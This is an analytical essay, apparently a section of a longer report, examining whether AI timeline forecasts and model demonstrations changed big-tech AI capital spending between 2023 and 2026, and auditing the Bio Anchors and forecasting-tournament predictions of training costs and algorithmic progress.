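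ChatGPT surprised people at Microsoft mainly because of the demand for it, rather than its ability. Altman called it a research preview that used existing technology, and Nadella has said that nobody expected it to be a product. At the end of January 2023, Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most its computers could handle, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. In a model of AI spending, this news would affect spending through expected revenue, even if the capability surprise were close to zero.

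Investors and rival companies that had not been negotiating with OpenAI since the summer learned about the ability and the demand at the same time, and most of their response came after January 2023.

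## Finding out whether public timelines and later demonstrations moved money, 2023 to 2026

The rest of the industry responded quickly to ChatGPT by ordering chips. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, forecast $11 billion of revenue for its next quarter, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. Its shares rose about 25 percent in after-hours trading. In 2024 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $250 billion on capital projects such as data centres and servers. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

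Several forecasts of very rapid AI progress were widely read between 2023 and 2026, but the evidence that they influenced spending is weaker than it is for Microsoft's early funding of OpenAI. It consists mostly of earnings calls, interviews and press reports rather than private emails. Earnings calls are roughly as reliable as sworn testimony, because American law punishes executives who mislead investors, but executives also use them to persuade shareholders to accept the spending.

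### "Situational Awareness" and the fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected worldwide AI investment to roughly double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He also expected the largest training cluster to cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026 and more than $1 trillion by 2030.

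He attributed the growth to a feedback loop. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that ChatGPT had set off an "extraordinary techno-capital acceleration", which he said became visible with Nvidia's results of May 2023. In the essay, revenue from AI products justifies larger clusters, so spending depends on that revenue. Most people who quote the dollar figures nevertheless treat them as a fixed schedule.

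The essay attracted attention. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he could imagine a general or national security official reading it and deciding to act. This was a prediction, and Aaronson did not identify any official who had done so. An AI governance expert told the magazine that Aschenbrenner had mostly written up what was already common wisdom. If the expert meant common wisdom among AI developers, the people who order the largest clusters had little to learn from the essay and would have been responding to the same evidence as Aschenbrenner.

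Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund, which he named Situational Awareness after the essay. Fortune reported in October 2025 that it held over $1.5 billion. According to the fund's filings, its largest position by March 2026 was Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell company (Fortune, 2026). It had also added to or opened positions in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and Cipher Mining, a cryptocurrency miner. The Free Press reported that the fund was also betting that shares of software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit would fall, because Aschenbrenner thought AI would destroy their business.

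The fund's growth is the best evidence that the essay moved money. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) lists returns of 56 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 439 percent in 2026 before the fund crashed in July. Together, those returns would multiply October's $1.5 billion by about 8.4, to less than $13 billion, but the fund peaked at $45 billion. Unless the October figure was badly out of date, investors must have added a great deal of new money. Some of them may have cared more about the returns than the essay, but the fund probably would not have existed without the essay.

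Other investors copied Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. Online followers searched its quarterly filings for tips, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). Financiers had come to use the name "Leopold trade" for investing in data-centre suppliers and betting against vulnerable software companies, according to a New Yorker article quoted by Prajan.

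When the fund bought CoreWeave shares on the stock exchange, the money went to the sellers, not to CoreWeave. The purchases could still have helped CoreWeave raise money by pushing up its share price, as in Soros's account, but this effect probably mattered more for small, heavily indebted suppliers than for Amazon or Google. A large direct effect is also unlikely because in October 2025 the whole fund was worth little more than 1 percent of what the four largest companies were spending each quarter.

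In July 2026 traders began to worry that AI infrastructure was not bringing in clear returns. Shares in memory-chip companies such as SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by 30 percent, and the semiconductor industry had its worst month on the stock market since 2002. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. At three borrowed dollars, a 25 percent fall in the shares wipes out the investor's own money. Banks demanded more cash, and the fund sold most of its public shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund.

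Rivals had made things worse by working out what the fund owned and betting that it would have to sell. This is a small example of a self-defeating forecast, because Aschenbrenner's view of AI had become so well known, and his positions so large, that other traders could profit by betting against him whether or not he was right.

The fund survived, losing 65 percent after fees in the third quarter but remaining up 88.5 percent for the year to September, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The figures are consistent, since a 439 percent gain followed by a 65 percent loss leaves an investor about 89 percent ahead. The fund's current size is less certain. Son's sources put it at around $10 billion at the end of July, but a 65 percent loss from $45 billion would leave nearly $16 billion. The fund has stopped borrowing and betting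 against shares, and isn't accepting new money. After the AI developer Anthropic, which had been the fund's largest private holding, listed its shares, about 70 percent of the portfolio was in public companies and 30 percent in private ones, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

Aschenbrenner made these disclosures in a letter of more than 160 pages to investors, dated 24 November 2026, which a stock analyst later posted online. The letter also forecast that full superintelligence would arrive in 2028. Anyone using this forecast should consider that he owns shares whose price depends partly on how many people believe him. He has much more reason to influence the market than he did in June 2024, although his losses also gave him a strong reason to get the timing right.

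There is good evidence that the essay influenced investors, but so far only assertions that it influenced what laboratories and cloud companies spend on computing.

### AI 2027 and METR's chart

*AI 2027*, the scenario whose influence Saffron Huang and one of its co-authors disagreed about, appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four colleagues. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and the American and Chinese governments must decide whether to slow down.

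US Vice President JD Vance is the most powerful person known to have read AI 2027. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The interview is good evidence that Vance read the scenario and had thought about the race it describes, but he did not attribute any policy to it, and his worry about China was common in Washington long before April 2025.

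Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommended *AI 2027* in his newsletter. But Anthropic can't have got its timeline from the scenario, because it had told the White House a month before the scenario's publication that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The influence may well have run mostly from AI developers to forecasters, since Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both learned what they knew about AI progress inside a laboratory.

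Kokotajlo's change of forecast also offers a rough test of whether the dates mattered to budgets. In late 2025 he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and moved his own expectations to around 2030. Weeks later, in January 2026, the four large companies announced plans to spend at least $640 billion that year, far more than in 2025. If their executives had been taking their timelines from the scenario, one would expect at least a pause. The test is weak because much else was happening, including growing sales, and because a warning like *AI 2027* could encourage restraint.

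Investors have made more direct use of a chart first published in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fitted a curve showing how the chance of success fell as tasks got longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself takes. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour.

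In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, extended the trend in an essay called "2026: This is AGI". They predicted that AI agents would reliably complete a full day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037, and they told founders to start companies that use these agents. Their prediction went further than METR's measurements allow, because a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable, and because METR's tasks were mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade.

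This case shows investors using a capability forecast to argue for investment, but it doesn't show that the forecast caused any investment. Sequoia had been an OpenAI shareholder since 2021, four years before the chart existed, and investors tend to publish charts that support what they already hold. Stronger evidence would be an investment committee memo in which someone changes the size of an investment because METR's trend had sped up or slowed down.

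The chart is still useful to a forecaster because it is probably the closest thing to a public measure of the capability surprise. Anyone can compare a new model's horizon with the trend on the day METR publishes it, then check whether spending plans change more after models that are well above the trend. *AI 2027* used the same trend to date the events in its scenario, so investors who consult both are counting some of the same evidence twice.

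### What the executives said

Altman's February 2025 post, "Three Observations", is the most explicit case for rising spending by anyone seeking the money. He wrote that intelligence grows logarithmically with resources, that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

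The conclusion depends almost entirely on the claim about value. If each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, the step after a $1 billion one will cost $10 billion and has to bring in more than that to be worth buying. Altman gave no data for the claim about value. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, and in January it had announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres with partners including SoftBank and Oracle.

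Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet and Google, gave a different reason for investing in July 2024, telling analysts that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought the risk of spending too little was higher.

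Zuckerberg told analysts during Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that he wanted to build capacity early so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, the company could use the computing for advertising and recommendations, and in the worst case it would slow construction while its business grew enough to use what it had already built.

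By this argument, a published timeline affects spending mainly when it moves an executive's estimate across a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that building too early would waste $200 billion and that being unprepared for superintelligence would cost Meta $2 trillion. Building early is then the better bet whenever the chance of superintelligence arriving soon is above about 9 percent. A forecast that raised Zuckerberg's estimate from 5 to 15 percent would change the decision, but one that raised it from 30 to 60 percent would not, because Meta would be building either way. Forecasters should therefore not assume that spending responds smoothly to expected timelines. Zuckerberg's estimate is probably well above his threshold.

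Nadella spends on a similar scale but rejects this way of talking. On Patel's podcast in February 2025 he said it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to claim they had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. He would rather see the world economy grow by 10 percent a year. His statement in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release of October 2026 is about capability, choice, control and cost efficiency for customers.

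How much executives talk about superintelligence is generally a poor guide to how much their companies spend. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention the word on earnings calls. In October 2026 the count was zero for both Amazon and Google, which together accounted for over 60 percent of the four companies' spending that quarter. Meta spent the least of the four, yet Zuckerberg began his statement in the results that Meta (2026) published a week earlier by describing progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". Executives may hold beliefs that they don't share with stock analysts, but judging by their public reasons, a modeller trying to predict these budgets would learn more from cloud sales than from anyone's AGI timeline.

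### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A month earlier it had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding research, failed experiments and the price of the chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

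In a compute forecast, DeepSeek's results would count as news about algorithmic progress. If developers were spending to reach a fixed level of ability, cheaper training should have led them to spend less. If they wanted as much ability as their budgets would buy, or expected cheaper AI to attract far more customers, they had no reason to cut spending and perhaps a reason to increase it. Many shareholders seem to have feared the first possibility. Nadella publicly took the second view within hours, citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource can increase total demand for it.

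The companies then reported what they planned to spend in 2025.

| Company | Plan for 2025, late January or early February | Plan for 2025, October |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion |
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91–93 billion |
| Amazon | about $100 billion | about $125 billion |

Measured at the midpoint of each range, the three plans grew by about a fifth in nine months. Meta set its January figure one trading day before the share-price fall and kept it afterwards. Newsday (2025) reported that Meta's October range was up from $66–72 billion earlier in the year. Microsoft stood by a plan to spend about $80 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2025.

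The clearest contrary evidence is a February 2025 report in which analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled leases on a couple of hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. They suspected that Microsoft had more capacity than it needed, partly because OpenAI was moving some of its work to other suppliers. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its pace in some places but would keep growing. The cancelled leases were a small part of its company-wide budget, and neither the analysts nor Microsoft blamed DeepSeek for the cancellations.

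Spending plans rose after DeepSeek demonstrated that less compute might be enough. That doesn't prove that DeepSeek raised them, because AI sales were also growing and nobody knows what the October plans would have been without it, but it does rule out a large cut. MacKenzie was right that the episode briefly threatened the investment boom, but the threat was to share prices, which fell while these three companies' budgets rose. This limits what statistical studies of share-price reactions can reveal about spending.

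The fall in semiconductor shares in July 2026 is a second test of the same kind, and another sell-off followed in October. Over those three months, the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 went from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. A forecaster who had linked spending to chip shares would have predicted a fall in spending that didn't happen, at least within a quarter.

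### Spending in late 2026 and who has signed for it

Fitzgerald compiled the following figures from the companies' results and earnings calls. The amount for Microsoft's quarter is the total minus the other three.

| Company | Spent, July to September 2026 | Guidance for 2026, in January | Guidance for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
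| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The quarter's total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a total of $1 trillion that year, about 37 percent more than in 2026, unless the industry deliberately slows down.

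These totals overstate AI spending. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's total for the quarter was for its cloud division, and the rest went to things such as warehouses and delivery. The totals also include computing for both training and running models, so none of them can be used as an estimate of the cost of the largest training run.

Microsoft has the clearest evidence of signed demand. At the end of September 2026, it had $677 billion of contracted business still to deliver, 73 percent more than a year earlier. Azure revenue grew by 48 percent. This suggests that its spending of $170 billion a year is more a response to orders than a bet on future AI, though the contracts also cover ordinary software subscriptions and much of the increase may come from OpenAI. The total rose by about $286 billion in the year, and OpenAI committed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.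 In January 2026, Microsoft attributed about 45 percent of its contracted business to OpenAI.

OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an article on a German technology site that labels its work AI-assisted. If that is right, one customer provided about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. But OpenAI can meet its $250 billion commitment only if its sales keep growing very fast or investors keep lending it money and buying its shares. Microsoft has a signed contract, but OpenAI's ability to pay depends on expectations about AI. A modeller who counts the contract as solid revenue has therefore shifted the uncertainty from Microsoft to OpenAI without reducing it.

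At the end of September, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. These are promises to its suppliers, so they show how much of its spending in the next few years Google has already decided, but they are not evidence of demand for its services. The commitments are more than four times what Google will spend on capital projects in 2026, though they also cover energy and inventory. Much of this money will be spent even if the models released in 2027 are disappointing, so any response to bad news would appear first in new commitments and later in capital spending.

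Meta's spending depends most on expectations. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so contracts with computing customers can explain little of its $135–145 billion in spending. Advertising revenue rose 26 percent on the year, but costs grew 68 percent. Its executives told analysts that Muse, its new family of AI models, is very expensive to run and will become profitable once its revenue grows and its efficiency improves more than tenfold. Meta expects that improvement within a year. Amazon is somewhere in between. Its customers are already buying AI computing, but it justified its 2027 plans to analysts by predicting that its cloud revenue could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

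Until recently these companies could pay for all of this from their existing businesses, so they had little reason to care whether stock market investors believed in AI. Over the 12 months to September, the four had $62 billion left after capital spending, down 70 percent from a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. Meta's shortfall was $2.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), and Google's was $9.1 billion. Companies that have to borrow or sell shares to keep building need outsiders to share their expectations. The share-price falls of January 2025 and July 2026 had little effect on budgets, but that may be a poor guide to what a similar fall would do in 2027.

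## Comparing past input forecasts with what was spent

In 2020, Cotra's Bio Anchors report forecast that some developer would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Two years later, experienced forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If that was the most expensive run of its time, the Bio Anchors forecast was about 2.5 times too high and the tournament forecast was too low by a factor of about 11.

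Neither forecast let spending respond to what new models could do, so feedback could explain both misses. But forecasters also misread the present, rely on old data and confuse quantities with similar names. Anyone auditing a forecast should rule out these errors before blaming feedback.

### How to audit an input

An auditor has to check that the forecast and the outcome measure the same thing. Operations per dollar shows how easily this goes wrong. In 2020 Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, and in 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10^18. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists her reasons. A newer chip did two to three times as much per dollar as the one she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed, and developers were getting about half of their chips' maximum speed instead of a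 third. Using the middle of each range, these corrections multiply to about 9.4, which is nearly the whole revision, so her error was mostly in her estimate of conditions in 2020 rather than in her forecast of later change.

Forecasters in the tournament instead predicted the retail price of chips, and their median answer for 2024 worked out at 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar. Epoch AI's estimate for the best chips in 2023 was 4.2 × 10^18, close to Cotra's revised figure and far above the other two. However, training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations and cost OpenAI about $50 million in 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, the same as Cotra's original figure. Presumably the chip estimate assumes processors running at full speed and leaves out much of the cost of servers, networking and power. A forecaster who multiplied a training budget by the higher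 number would overstate the compute about tenfold.

The spending comparison has the same problem. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's answers with the inputs to a model by Epoch AI, and it pairs a forecast of the largest run by the end of 2024 with an estimate of the largest "reasonable" run of 2023.

Once the forecast and the spending data use the same definitions, the auditor can split the forecast's error into an error in the starting level and an error in growth, which add up when measured in orders of magnitude. Results that appear after the forecast can change only the growth, so feedback from them can't explain a wrong starting level. The auditor can also extend the old trend from the correct starting level. If that roughly matches what was spent, no new response by investors is needed to explain the outcome, although the old trend may itself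 have depended on investors responding.

### How Bio Anchors reached $1 billion

Cotra's spending path starts at about $1 million, roughly what it cost to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. Reaching $1 billion in five years takes ten doublings, or one every six months. She thought this rate was consistent with the recent pace of growth and with the resources of companies such as Google.

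Hadshar links her view of the recent pace to OpenAI's 2018 chart, on which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Cotra's rate was slower, but the OpenAI trend was already stalling when she published. Danny Hernandez, who wrote the OpenAI post with Amodei, later said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that spending had more recently been growing two- to fourfold a year. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, the top of his range.

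Cotra also thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost only about $4.6 million in 2020, but that doesn't show she was wrong about that year, because she expected the largest runs to be unreleased, and perhaps two to eight times as big as AlphaStar at the time she wrote. GPT-4's cost of $50 million in 2022 suggests that her forecast was about a year early.

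For the period after 2025, she asked how much a company would spend if it had already paid for $1 billion training runs and believed it could train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. She thought a large technology company could borrow another $100–500 billion against its market value, and that such companies would grow if AI kept improving. This suggested that a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project by 2040.

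She then guessed that salaries, data and smaller experiments would make the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run. Going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years, which she called about two years. In her model, spending grows faster than the economy until it reaches 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, then grows with GDP at 3 percent a year. She chose this ceiling by looking at the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 percent of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. Hadshar uses the single doubling time in Cotra's model, 2.5 years, for everything after 2025.

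Cotra's reasoning treats spending as endogenous, since companies pay more because they expect a transformative model, but her calculation treats it as exogenous. She also predicted that there was enough excitement about deep learning to fund training runs of a few hundred million dollars based on promising research alone. GPT-4.5's cost is in that range, although by 2024 OpenAI also had a great deal of revenue.

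In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, but she lowered her odds of a $1 billion run by 2025 because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard, making such a run "a little less likely". She seems to have been right to lower the odds, though perhaps not because of the downturn. ChatGPT came out three months later, and the largest companies' budgets have since held up through two falls in AI shares, so share prices are a weak basis for revising a spending forecast.

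### Why the tournament expected $35 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to forecast better, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks. Participants worked in teams, argued in writing and summarised their reasons. About 30 of the superforecasters predicted how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

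The forecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. Each also gave a 95th percentile, a figure they thought spending had only a 5 percent chance of exceeding, and the median of these was about $70 million. GPT-4.5 cost almost six times that. Their median for the largest run of 2050 was around $300 million, which implies that spending would double every 8.4 years, or grow about 9 percent a year. OpenAI apparently passed $300 million 25 years earlier than that.

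Hadshar collected the teams' reasons. One team wrote that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", because AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022, had cost about the same. Another calculated that staying on OpenAI's 2018 trend would have required a training run costing $0.2–1.5 billion in 2021, and noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Cotra was looking at the same trend, and this team was right that it had broken.

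Forecasters gave other reasons to expect lower spending. One team thought easy money might be ending because Meta and Google were cutting costs. Some forecasters thought companies had been spending for status and would soon be more sensible. One team expected a shortage of good training text to keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model published that year. Several expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the demand for larger models. Shareholders feared the same thing in 2025, when DeepSeek released its cheap model.

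A team also described the feedback loop, writing that developers would probably spend more on complex projects as AI created value. It gave this as a reason to forecast higher, but its own median forecast for 2024 was $25 million. Knowing about the loop evidently didn't help the team much without an estimate of how strongly spending would respond.

Discussion moved the experts' spending forecasts further from what was actually spent. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. The experts' final forecasts were still closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were.

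These differences greatly affect timeline forecasts. With Cotra's inputs, her model gave a 46 percent chance that a developer could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050. When Hadshar replaced her inputs for spending, prices and algorithms with the superforecasters' medians, the chance fell to 20 percent, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters' slower spending growth accounted for more of the change than any other input.

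The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which covers the 38 questions that had resolved, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6 percent. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumes nothing will change or one that extends the current trend. The institute's summary gives no result for the training-cost question, but a no-change rule starting from $10 million would have done even worse on it than the forecasters.

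### How much of the spending miss was feedback

The forecasters submitted their final answers on 31 October 2022, 30 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's popularity soon undermined several of their reasons, such as the end of easy money and the doubt that AI would make a profit. This looks like a clear example of spending responding to a demonstration that the forecasters could not have seen.

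The forecast looks less accurate if the forecasters started from the $10 million that one team cited. OpenAI spent about $50 million on GPT-4 during 2022, though it did not release the model until March 2023, so that starting level was about five times too low.

| | Forecasters' view | Epoch AI's estimates | Error, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2022 | $10 million | $50 million | 0.70 |
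| Growth from 2022 to the end of 2024 | 3.5 times | 8 times | 0.36 |
| Largest run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | $400 million | 1.06 |

About two-thirds of the miss therefore already existed when the tournament closed, so feedback from ChatGPT can explain at most the remaining third. Outside cost estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would change these shares. The forecasters may also have suspected that unreleased runs cost more than $10 million, although their written reasons didn't mention unreleased models.

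The remaining third can also be explained without faster growth in spending. Over the longer term, the cost of the largest runs has grown roughly 2.5 times a year. Starting from $50 million in mid-2022, that rate gives about $490 million at the end of 2024, slightly more than GPT-4.5 cost. A forecaster who knew GPT-4's budget and extended the old trend would have come very close without considering how investors react to a chatbot.

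Feedback is still a reasonable explanation for why the trend continued. The forecasters gave sensible reasons for expecting growth to nearly stop, and it could well have slowed if the 2022 downturn had lasted and nobody had found a popular use for language models. GPT-4's budget was probably also a response to earlier results, since OpenAI had used scaling laws to justify GPT-3. But that response happened privately before the forecast, so even a forecaster with a perfect model of feedback would have needed to know what OpenAI had just spent.

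The same explanation fits Bio Anchors poorly, because its 2025 figure was 0.4 orders of magnitude too high, and stronger spending in response to good results would have made it too low. Cotra had also built much of that response into her path by assuming that companies would see a transformative model as within reach. Some of the error could come from a slower response than she expected between 2018 and 2022, or from her choice of a trend that was about to end.

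Her forecast of the 2025 spending level was much more accurate than her growth rates. She expected spending to grow fourfold a year until 2025, but it grew about 2.5 times a year. After 2025, she expected growth of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, well below the recent trend. This slower rate may still prove right. Her path implies $4–6 billion for a training run in 2030, in line with Epoch AI's projection.

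### Checking the 2026 retrospective

Bio Anchors' dates now look much too late, and the best-known explanation is algorithmic progress. In February 2026 the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten published a retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which took its numbers from a 2025 report card by John Crox. The report card compared Epoch AI's estimates with the inputs to Tom Davidson's model, which extended Cotra's work.

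Astral Codex Ten found that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on operations per dollar. They left out the length of training runs, which has been growing. Their largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent, a threefold gain. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

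The 10.7 figure is sound. Allowing for rounding, it is 3.6 times more training compute multiplied by 3.0 times better algorithms. If anything, it is a little low, because Epoch AI's longer-term estimate is that training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year. But the blog's forecast of 3.6 looks like a mistake, because it matches the observed growth in training compute alone.

The report card gives 2.5 as the forecast rate in Davidson's model and about 12 as the observed rate. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 give a rate similar to Davidson's forecast. She assumed that spending and operations per dollar would each double every 2.5 years, which is growth of 1.32 times a year. Her halving times for algorithms ranged from 2 to 3.5 years, which is growth of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year. Multiplying the three growth rates gives between 2.1 and 2.5.

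| Growth per year | Forecast | Observed | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, in the retrospective | 3.6 | 10.7 | 0.47 |
| Effective compute, in the report card | 2.5 | about 12 | 0.68 |
| Algorithmic progress alone | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.36 |

Algorithmic progress is the largest single error with either set of numbers, making up 77 percent of the gap with the retrospective's but only 53 percent with the report card's. The rest is training compute, which also grew faster than Davidson's model allowed, so the spending forecast was not quite as accurate as the blog suggests. Cotra's forecast compares worse in its later years than in its earlier ones, since the fourfold growth in spending she forecast up to 2025 would have given effective compute a growth rate of about 7.

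The blog also says that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives artificial general intelligence in 2030. The report card reached that date by making two changes. Updating the growth rates moved the date at which AI could do all economic tasks from 2040 to late 2034. Assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5 percent of AI research tasks cut the compute requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. With both changes, the central date was late 2028, and the average over several scenarios was around 2030. Better forecasts of spending and algorithms would therefore have fixed only about half of the error in the date. Feedback in the inputs could not have fixed the other half, because spending doesn't change the compute requirement.

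### Did spending speed up algorithmic progress?

If good results attracted money, and developers spent it on researchers and experiments that sped up algorithmic progress, then the largest error in Bio Anchors would be a feedback error. It would be in the forecast of algorithmic progress, though most people look for feedback errors in a different input.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. GPT-4.5's final training run, at $400 million, was about 6 percent of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute that year. The tournament's question and Cotra's path covered only the final run, so they could not have included most of the money that arrived after ChatGPT.

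Davidson's model includes this effect. As he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he used standard growth models from economics, in which research spending drives progress in both hardware and algorithms, and he assumed that spending would accelerate as AI improved. By default, each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Before investors recognize AI's value, inputs grow about 18 percent a year, so algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.18^1.25, or about 1.23, each year.

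The same formula gives threefold progress if inputs grow 2.4 times a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The report card used 2.4 in order to match the observed threefold progress, so the match is not evidence that research spending caused that progress. Testing this would require a separate count of researchers and experimental compute. OpenAI's compute figures at least make growth of that size believable.

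Cotra's method for arriving at 30 percent suggests a more ordinary explanation. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained well-known image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, equivalent to a 1.68-fold efficiency gain each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because, she argued, large groups of researchers can directly optimise a narrow benchmark, and nobody can yet do that for transformative AI.

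Her adjustment accounts for 0.11 of the 0.36 orders of magnitude by which she missed. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu measured progress in image recognition again and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement per year. Their data covered much of the same period as Hernandez and Brown's, so the two estimates differ mostly because of how progress was measured. That difference accounts for another 0.18. The remaining 0.08, about a fifth of the miss, could come from a real acceleration or from differences between images and text. According to Astral Codex Ten, the estimate was also low because matching AlexNet is an easy task on which researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks.

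Later estimates for language models mostly agree with the threefold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, cites estimates of yearly improvement of 2.8 times from Epoch AI (a halving of required compute every eight months), about 3 times from Gundlach and colleagues, and about 4 times from Amodei. Epoch AI's figure is an average for 2012 to 2023, mostly before the investment boom. If algorithms were already improving almost threefold a year then, Cotra's 30 percent was wrong whether or not the boom sped them up.

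Amodei, who led the OpenAI team behind the 1.68 figure, thinks progress has sped up. In January 2025 he guessed that the rate had risen to about 4. If he is right, acceleration could explain about two-fifths of the miss instead of a fifth. But this is one person's guess, and he runs a company that benefits from both fast progress and the spending that funds it.

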